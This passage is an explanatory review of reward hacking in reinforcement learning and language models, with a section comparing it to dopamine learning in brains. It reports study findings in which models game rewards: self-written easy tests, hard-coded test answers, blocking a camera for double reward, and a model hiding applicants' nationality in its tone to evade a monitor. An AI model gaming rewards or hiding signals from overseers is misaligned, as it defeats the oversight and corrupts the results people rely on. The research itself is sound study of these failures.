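With a hard limit of K on the cost, the number of patches that have gone from view can exceed the number the robot has delivered by at most K. This holds in every episode, not just on average.

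The experiment subtracted twice the cost from the reward, which is a fixed penalty rather than a hard limit. The trained robot covered no dirt and delivered two of the four patches. It was carrying a third at the end, which matches the equation (3 = 2 + 1). Its final sensor reading equalled that of the robot trained without the penalty, which had delivered nothing. The comparison overstates the penalty's effect because the penalised robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning.

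The equation also shows that writing this cost required Osei to know enough to write the correct reward, because subtracting the cost once from the number of patches gone from view gives exactly the number delivered. *Correlated Proxies* similarly objects that constraints in general move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints. Constraints are most useful when a designer can name a forbidden action but can't say how large a penalty it deserves.

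### Planning one step at a time

Some exploits need preparation. An agent that writes its own tests, for example, can write easy ones first and then pass them with poor code. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive to prepare. They train each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is a judgement of how useful the step looks for the future:

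reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

MONA ignores later rewards, as if the discount factor were 0. Suppose an agent writes tests and then code. Thorough tests and easy tests both get 0.9 for being valid, and the code then earns 0.5 on the thorough tests or 1.0 on the easy ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the easy tests because their total is 1.9 rather than 1.4. MONA counts only the 0.9 that either set of tests gets, so the agent has no reason to make the tests easier.

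Farquhar and colleagues ran this test with a Gemini model. Ordinary training produced a higher measured reward than MONA, but the resulting code did worse on a separate set of good tests, although the overseer gave the same feedback in both cases. The setup was somewhat artificial, because the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

In another task, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and with suspicion for an English one. With MONA,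 it reached about the highest score that was possible without using nationality.

The approval must not depend on what happens after the step. When the researchers based it on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden signals returned, because a summary that leaked nationality led to better decisions and so earned more approval. In a simple grid, agents with a longer planning horizon learned to block a camera and collect the same reward twice. Shortening the horizon prevented this, but an agent with a very short horizon could fail at the task altogether if the approval was too noisy.

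MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step, such as hard-coding the expected test answers. It also prevents the agent from learning good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. For this reason, they did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025.

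### Repairing the reward instead

Designers usually respond to an exploit by changing the reward function to stop rewarding it, as Cursor did when it began to count invalid tool calls as failures. A successful repair removes the incentive while leaving the agent free to find unusual solutions. Telling a model that hacking is allowed can limit the spread of other misbehaviour, but the exploit still earns reward. Repair requires someone to notice the exploit first, whereas restraints on the agent can work against exploits that nobody has found.

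Shihab compared several remedies in simulated tasks. The performance cost is the loss in the agent's legitimate performance.

| Remedy | Reduction in hacking | Performance cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing the reward | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| Constraints on behaviour | 28.1% | 5.7% |
| Rewards for several objectives | 41.3% | 6.8% |
| Adversarial training | 47.8% | 8.4% |
| Combined approach | 54.6% | 9.1% |

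Rebalancing the reward removed the most hacking for each point of performance lost. This supports repairing the reward where possible, and so does the link Shihab found between hacking and how well the reward matches the true objective. However, Shihab's environments had clearly defined true objectives, which make flaws easier to find, and Shihab expects worse trade-offs in real use.

### Does steadier training reduce hacking?

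More stable learning could increase or reduce reward hacking, just as better learning would have kept the agent in the grid out of the +5 pit but not the +20 pit.

Fu and colleagues' experiments come closest to separating the effect of steadier learning from the effect of limiting the reward an exploit can get. Squashing the scores made the value function's errors smaller and steadier, and it helped less with GRPO, which has no value function, so some of its benefit probably came from steadier learning. But squashing also reduced the reward an exploit could get. Another method in the comparison standardised the scores by their running mean and spread, a common way to keep updates at a manageable size. This preserves the relative differences between scores at any given moment, and the model trained with it still hacked the reward, winning only 0.03% of comparisons. This result doesn't fully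 separate the two effects either, because rescaling the reward also changes the relative strength of the KL penalty.

Instability can end reward hacking. When Fu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on raw scores, it hacked the reward from about step 1,500 to step 2,500. The proxy reward then collapsed, and the win rate fell to zero. A steadier algorithm might have prevented that collapse and let the hacking continue. Unstable training similarly limited the harm in Williams and colleagues' longer conversations.

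Shihab's comparison of algorithms suggests the opposite. In expert-labelled episodes, hacking was least common with Soft Actor-Critic (17.8%) and most common with A3C (26.4%), which runs many copies of the agent in parallel. Shihab attributes the difference to Soft Actor-Critic's cautious updates and A3C's aggressive exploration. The two algorithms differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of stability.

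None of these experiments changed only the stability of learning while keeping the reward and its penalties the same, so it remains untested whether steadier training makes reward hacking less likely or only lets it go on longer.

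## How do brains compare as reward learners?

Animals also learn by trial and error from rewards such as food and water. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine in animal brains carries a signal much like the temporal-difference error. Brains can therefore fail in the same two ways as artificial agents, because a drug can supply reward that serves no need and the learning itself can become unstable. Yet most animals learn throughout their lives without a lasting collapse. They also seldom engage in wireheading, or obtaining reward by acting on the reward signal itself instead of doing the task.

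### Dopamine as a prediction error

The idea that learning depends on surprise came from experiments on behaviour. In the 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue alongside it. The rats learned nothing about the second cue, even though the outcome always followed it. Psychologists call this blocking. If the first cue already predicts an outcome of 1, the prediction error is 1 − 1 = 0, so the animal doesn't learn about the second cue.

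*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces how this idea passed into computer science as temporal-difference learning and then returned to biology. In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague showed that the firing of 55% to 80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded in macaques rose and fell much like a temporal-difference error. Neuroscientists call this signal a reward prediction error. The table shows the pattern for a drop of juice worth 1, ignoring discounting.

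| Event | r + V(s′) − V(s) | Firing of the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | 1 + 0 − 0 = +1 | Rises |
| Cue that predicts juice | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | Rises |
| Expected juice arrives | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | Doesn't change |
| Expected juice fails to arrive | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Falls |

These recordings showed only a correlation, so later experiments changed the neurons' activity directly. When Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats, the rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored because of blocking. Silencing dopamine neurons had the same effect as a negative prediction error.

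### A circuit that computes the error

To produce such a signal, the brain has to compare its current value estimate with the previous one. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) reports a circuit in mice that does this.

Researchers let mice smell an odour, then used light to stimulate dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain, in place of a real reward. During training, dopamine release began to rise at the odour and to dip when the expected stimulation didn't come. Neurons in this region that carry the D1 dopamine receptor behaved like a value estimate, responding more and more strongly to the odour but not to the dopamine itself.

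The researchers then activated the D1 neurons directly, in seven patterns, in mice without this training. If these neurons carry the value V and no reward arrives, the error should be γV′ − V, where V′ is the newer estimate. A jump in value from 0 to 10 should cause a burst of dopamine, and a drop back to 0 should cause a dip. While the value stays at 10, the error with γ at 0.9 should be 9 − 10 = −1, so dopamine should be slightly below normal. Dopamine release followed this pattern, including the small drop during steady activation, when a circuit that detected only change would have returned to normal.

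In another experiment, thirsty mice received real water after an odour. Silencing part of the nucleus accumbens increased the dopamine response to expected water but not to unexpected water, and reduced the response to the odour. This fits the theory, because without a value estimate the water would be surprising even after the odour.

The evidence for the circuit is strong, but it comes mostly from artificial stimulation. The mice's learned responses to the odour and to the missing stimulation were only about 5% as large as their response to unexpected water. Campbell and colleagues also accept that natural behaviour involves other circuits.

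They suggest that the balance between fast excitation and delayed inhibition in this circuit sets the discount factor. They estimate γ at about 0.53 per second, so a reward five seconds away would keep only 4% of its value. Another study in mice put γ at about 0.9, which would leave 59%.

### Learning backwards from the reward

A rival theory holds that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, ANCCR, which members of the same group had proposed earlier.

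The model first learns how often a cue precedes a reward, then uses Bayes' rule to work out how often a reward follows the cue:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

Suppose a mouse hears 20 tones and receives 10 drops of sugar water in an hour, and a tone precedes nine of the drops. Then p(cue | reward) is 0.9. Multiplying this by 10/20, the ratio of drops to tones, gives p(reward | cue) = 0.45, so sugar water follows 45% of the tones.

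The model updates p(cue | reward) only when a reward arrives, but it updates the overall rates of cues and rewards continuously. These estimates have to cover the same stretch of the past, so if rewards come a tenth as often, each reward must change p(cue | reward) ten times as much.

Burke and colleagues played thirsty mice a brief tone before each drop of sugar water and varied the wait between trials. They counted how many trials passed before the mice began to lick when they heard the tone.

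| Wait between trials | Trials before learning | Total wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When waits between trials ranged from 30 seconds to 10 minutes, the mice needed about the same total time to learn, however many rewards they received. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after 36 trials with one-minute waits and after 3.6 with ten-minute waits. The rule failed for one-hour waits, where it predicted learning in 1.3 trials.

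Another experiment separated the time between rewards from the time between tones. Mice that heard a tone every minute but received sugar water after only half the tones needed 45 rewards to learn, about half as many as mice that received it after every tone. Tests on other groups of mice ruled out the number of trials per day and the overall rate of sounds as explanations. Extra chocolate milk between trials slowed learning only slightly, so the learning rate seems to depend mainly on the time between rewards of the same kind.

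This is a problem for standard temporal-difference models, in which a designer chooses the learning rate and more rewarded trials normally mean more learning. None of the settings Burke and colleagues tried reproduced the rule. When they made the learning rate proportional to the time between rewards, the temporal-difference model came much closer, although ANCCR still fit better. They object that temporal-difference learning doesn't explain why the rate should change this way.

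The two findings in mice can both be right, because Campbell and colleagues studied how the brain computes an error, while Burke and colleagues studied how much the animal learns from each reward. Other results are harder to reconcile with a dopamine signal that carries only value. Dudhabhate and Costa describe dopamine neurons that respond when one reward replaces another of similar value and experiments in which dopamine supports learning without any reward. The evidence that some dopamine neurons carry something close to a temporal-difference error is therefore stronger than the evidence that the brain as a whole runs the standard algorithm.

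### Drugs and a surprise that never fades

If dopamine teaches the brain what to value, a drug that releases dopamine could teach it the wrong thing. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed that addictive drugs cause a surge that no prediction can cancel. In simplified form, the error becomes

δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

where D is the surge. The error never falls below D, so every dose raises the drug's value again.

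Suppose food and a drug each give a reward of 1, and nothing else of value follows either. The drug's surge is 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1. The value of the food levels off at 1. The value of the drug passes 1 at the 11th dose, then rises by 0.05 with each further dose, reaching about 5.5 after 100 doses and 50 after 1,000. In this model, the drug corrupts the teaching signal and makes learning unstable. The surge makes the value estimate grow without limit, as bootstrapping can in Q-learning.

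Blocking experiments can test Redish's model. In the model, if a tone already predicts a drug, the error when the drug arrives is still at least D, so an animal should keep learning about a light added later, and blocking should not occur. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) found that it did occur in rats given cocaine. However, Jaffe and colleagues (2014) found no blocking in the rats that responded most strongly for nicotine. The model, at least in its simplest form, therefore fits cocaine badly, but it may describe some drugs in some animals.

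Steinberg's experiment shows that artificial dopamine activity can overcome blocking, so the mechanism is possible. But in Campbell and colleagues' mice, the dopamine response to stimulation shrank when an odour cue predicted it, so the brain can apparently offset at least part of an artificial signal.

An agent can also act like an addict when its learning rule is working normally. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) derived conditions under which Q-learning agents playing the video game Snake develop "addictive" policies towards a drug-like reward. The discount factor, γ, could produce such a condition. Suppose a drug gives a reward of 10 now and a penalty of 1 on each of the next 20 steps, for a net loss of 10. With γ at 0.9, the discounted penalties total only 7.9, so the agent does best by taking the drug. With γ at 0.99, they total 18.0, and the agent does best by avoiding it. In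 this example, a short horizon is enough to make the drug attractive without a surge.

### Mood as a distorted reward

Mood can change how large a reward seems. Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, modelled this as

perceived reward = actual reward × f^m

where m is the person's mood, from −1 to +1, and f is how strongly mood affects that person. With f at 1.5, a prize of 10 seems like 15 in the best mood and 6.7 in the worst. With f at 1, mood has no effect.

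In the model, mood follows recent prediction errors, which creates a loop. A run of pleasant surprises improves the person's mood, so the next rewards seem larger and bring more pleasant surprises. Expectations then rise to match the inflated rewards. If the person now expects 15 and their mood returns to neutral, the same prize of 10 gives an error of −5. Mood then falls, later rewards seem smaller than they are, and expectations eventually drop far enough for ordinary prizes to become pleasant surprises again.

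To test this, Eldar and Niv had people play slot machines before and after a large win or loss in a prize draw. People who had reported unstable moods tended to favour machines they had played after a win and to undervalue those they had played after a loss. People with stable moods showed much less of this bias.

Mood did not change what the slot machines paid, so the fault was in how the learner registered the reward. In Eldar and Niv's model, mood changes the scale of new rewards but leaves old expectations unchanged. PopArt, which rescales learning targets in game-playing agents, avoids a similar problem by adjusting its old estimates whenever the scale changes.

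### Rewards that stop at enough

Food is rewarding to a hungry animal but not to a full one. This limits how much an animal can gain from pursuing any one reward, whereas the boat in CoastRunners could always score more by going round again.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review a theory of such rewards that Keramati and Gutkin published in 2014. The theory gives each bodily need a set point, such as a normal temperature or level of blood sugar. The drive, D, measures how far the body is from its set points, and a homeostatic reward is the reduction in drive:

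r = D(before) − D(after)

One version squares the distance from the set point. A two-unit meal is then worth 16 − 4 = 12 to an animal that is four units short of food, 4 to one that is two units short, and −4 to one that is already full.

This reward also makes the animal cautious. When it is four units short, a certain two-unit meal is worth 12, while an even chance of four units or nothing is worth an average of 8. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, with discounting, maximising these rewards is the same as minimising the body's future distance from its set points. An agent can therefore learn to act before a need appears. In one simulation, an animal learned to shiver when it heard a bell that signalled coming cold.

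Homeostatic rewards telescope when summed, like potential-based shaping rewards, so an agent's total reward can't exceed its initial drive. Some researchers have proposed such bounded goals as safer targets for artificial agents, because extreme behaviour earns no extra reward.

### An agent with a reset button

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether this limit protects an agent that can tamper with its own needs. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid, earning up to 1 for success. It also had three needs, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5, so the drive, which was the sum of their squares, started at 0.75.

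In half of the comparison, one extra action reset all three needs to zero. Taking it at the start earned a reward of 0.75, but repeating it earned little because needs grew by only 1/160 per step. After 16 steps, each need would be back to 0.1, and taking the action again would earn 0.03.

An episode that failed the task could therefore never return more than 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the grid and found that each had a successful route returning at least 1.46. The best of these routes used the reset once or twice and then finished the task.

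PPO nevertheless solved the task in only 2 of 80 runs with the reset, compared with 71 of 80 without it. It solved a second task in none of the 20 runs with the reset and all 20 without it.

The reward as written favoured finishing, so this is a failure of learning rather than a misspecified reward. The grid agent that settled for the +5 pit failed in a similar way. The agents with a reset button acted almost at random rather than fixating on it. They pressed it on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the settings, compared with 14% for random choice. This kept their needs low and earned them 93% to 96% of the maximum reward available from relief.

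Metoyer suggests that frequent small rewards from the button outweighed the rare reward for reaching the goal, but did not test this explanation. Penalizing the agent for each press restored its performance on the task. The table covers runs with a growth rate of 1/160.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
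| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

If nothing else relieves the agent's needs, a press with a penalty of 0.01 becomes worthwhile about 10 steps after the last press, and one with a penalty of 0.1 only after about 30. Metoyer had expected the agents to keep pressing at a penalty of 0.1 and to solve about 3 of 20 runs, so the success was a surprise.

The needs helped when the agent couldn't tamper with them. In the same setting, PPO solved the task in 20 of 20 runs with needs it couldn't tamper with, 11 of 20 with the task reward alone, and 1 of 20 with needs it could reset freely. A designer who can't protect such a signal from tampering may therefore do better without it.

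Even without the button, some agents tried to get relief by repeatedly dropping and picking up the key. None did so when their needs grew slowly, but 18 of 20 did when each need grew by 1/30 per step. This behaviour also earned less reward than finishing the task. In the second task, all but 1 of the 80 agents had stopped doing this by the end of training, and the remaining agent solved the task anyway. The experiments used two small tasks and one set of PPO settings, apart from a few variations. Metoyer did not vary the entropy bonus, which might matter for agents that never stopped acting at random.

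### Different rewards for different parts of the brain

The researcher Steven Byrnes argues that AI developers should study the rewards evolution built into brains. Most reinforcement learning research is about how to maximise a reward, and much less is about which reward to choose. Human rewards include pain and hunger, but they also help produce compassion and respect for norms, at least sometimes. Byrnes thinks finding out how they do so could suggest rewards for advanced AI.

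Byrnes (2021), in *Reward Is Not Enough*, gives the example of a songbird whose brain can judge how good its song sounds. Song quality is the obvious reward, but the bird must also decide when to practise and when to look for food, and it needs the most practice when it sings badly.

Suppose foraging earns a reward of 0.4 and singing earns a reward equal to the song's quality, which runs from 0 to 1. A young bird whose song quality is 0.2 would forage instead of singing and never improve. Rewarding improvement instead doesn't solve the problem. If each session raises quality by 0.01, practice earns 0.01 and the bird still forages.

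Byrnes describes a solution with two reward signals. The part of the brain that controls the notes receives more reward for a better song. The part that decides how to spend time receives more reward for practising when the song is worse. If the reward for practising is 1 minus the song's quality, the young bird gets 0.8 when its quality is 0.2 and continues practising until its quality reaches 0.6. Byrnes credits the neuroscientists Fee and Goldberg with the account of how real songbirds do this.

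Perception needs even more protection from reward. Byrnes imagines a camper called Ned who wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider. If the bad experience retrained his entire brain, he might sensibly become less keen on camping, but he might also learn to keep his eyes shut or to see spiders as something else. Brains avoid such wishful thinking by training much of perception to predict sensory input, whether it is pleasant or unpleasant.

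In Byrnes's account, the brainstem and hypothalamus calculate the main rewards and seem to do little or no learning. If reward trained them, they could learn to produce high reward whatever happened. In Metoyer's experiment, by contrast, one of the agent's actions directly changed the needs from which the program calculated its reward.

Byrnes suggests that an advanced AI might likewise need one reward for making plans and another for telling people about them. Otherwise, a system strongly motivated to design a better solar panel might choose its words to manipulate its users. Byrnes offers no detailed design and warns that parts with different rewards might try to trick each other.

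### Does the learner come to want reward?

Byrnes and Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, reject the assumption that an agent trained on reward must have reward as its goal. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it. Someone who enjoys a pizza with friends becomes more likely to think "the pizza shop is nearby" and go in. Reward strengthens thoughts about reward itself only if the person was having them at the time.

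Turner applies this to a robot whose reward button is pressed when it puts away rubbish. Training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. Later, the robot may understand that if it pressed the button itself, it would be trained to press the button more. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish has a reason not to press it, because it would end up clearing less. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason. For example, someone who cares about their dog doesn't want to become a person who cares only about a drug.

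Training selects agents that get high reward, but it need not produce agents that want reward. Turner argues that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, an agent that seeks red objects does just as well as one that wants reward. Similarly, evolution selected animals for leaving descendants but did not make people care above all about leaving as many as possible.

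Some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the agent tries every action often enough. Turner points out that people can avoid addiction by never trying a drug, and a real robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself. Designers should therefore keep the reward button away from an agent until it can understand what pressing it would do.

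Metoyer's agents had the button from the beginning and pressed it by chance while exploring, which is the situation Turner warns about. But their behaviour was nearly random, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether they came to want reward.

Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion for agents that plan. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), Byrnes compares such an agent to a person whose desires a demon keeps editing. Whenever a reward differs from what the agent expected, the demon adjusts the agent's desire for whatever the agent is thinking about. The agent pursues its desires, which usually concern things in the world. It may also come to want reward for its own sake, but Byrnes expects this to be one desire among many, as it is for most people.

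Blocking helps to explain why learning about the brain signals that accompany a reward need not make those signals desirable in themselves. Once a child has learned that sweets are good, sweets stop producing prediction errors. When the child later learns that certain brain signals accompany sweets, no error remains to make the signals desirable. If a drug did keep producing the error, as in Redish's model, it would remove this protection.

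Turner and Byrnes differ mainly in how much they expect from the choice of reward. Turner advises designers to stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise and to use reward as a schedule for building good habits of thought, while Byrnes considers reward design central to the problem. Byrnes also treats it as an open question whether a robot would try to seize its reward button, whereas Turner considers this unlikely without a specific reason. Turner's essay covers methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly, while Byrnes has in mind agents that learn a model of the world and plan with it.

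Critics reply that Turner's argument is too narrow. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online question about the essay, cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's argument is weakest for a program that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward. But such a program learns its predictions, so it may still pursue something that only resembled reward in training.

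Language models present another difficulty because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner's essay left this case open, but Turner has since accepted that this earlier exposure makes it easier for training to strengthen reasoning about reward. During training, o3 checkpoints became more sensitive to a grader's preferences, which fits this concern but doesn't prove that reward was their goal.

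### Where the comparison fails

The analogy with brains is weakest for misspecification. The designer of a boat-racing agent wants the boat to finish the race, and that goal provides a true reward against which to judge the score. The brain's rewards evolved without a designer, spreading because animals whose rewards led them to eat, mate and avoid danger left more descendants. Someone who uses contraception may therefore lower their evolutionary fitness without failing at anything that they or anyone else wanted.

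Evolution is also easy to confuse with learning during a lifetime. Byrnes criticises *Reward Is Enough*, a paper by David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, for this confusion. The paper argues that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. Evolution produced intelligence by selecting for fitness, but a single animal's dopamine system works alongside innate circuits and other forms of learning that do not maximise the animal's reward. The dopamine system's success therefore doesn't show that a reward signal is enough by itself.

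Individual differences also complicate the comparison. Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026) object in *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* that reinforcement learning studies usually report the best or average agent, while real animals differ consistently from one another. An early bad experience can make one animal avoid an option for life, so it never discovers that the option is usually good. This resembles a failure of exploration in an artificial agent, but a population may benefit from having both bold and cautious animals.

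People also keep learning while they act. *Two notions of a goal* contrasts them with agents whose training stops before deployment. A new drug can change what a person wants at any age, but a reward cannot change the policy of a model with fixed weights until developers train it again.

Language models begin reinforcement learning with a policy learned from human text, which includes descriptions of rewards, tests and ways to cheat. Burke and colleagues' mice had to learn from experience that a tone meant sugar water. A language model can act on a written statement about what earns reward before it has received any, so animal experiments provide little evidence about how it will use that knowledge.
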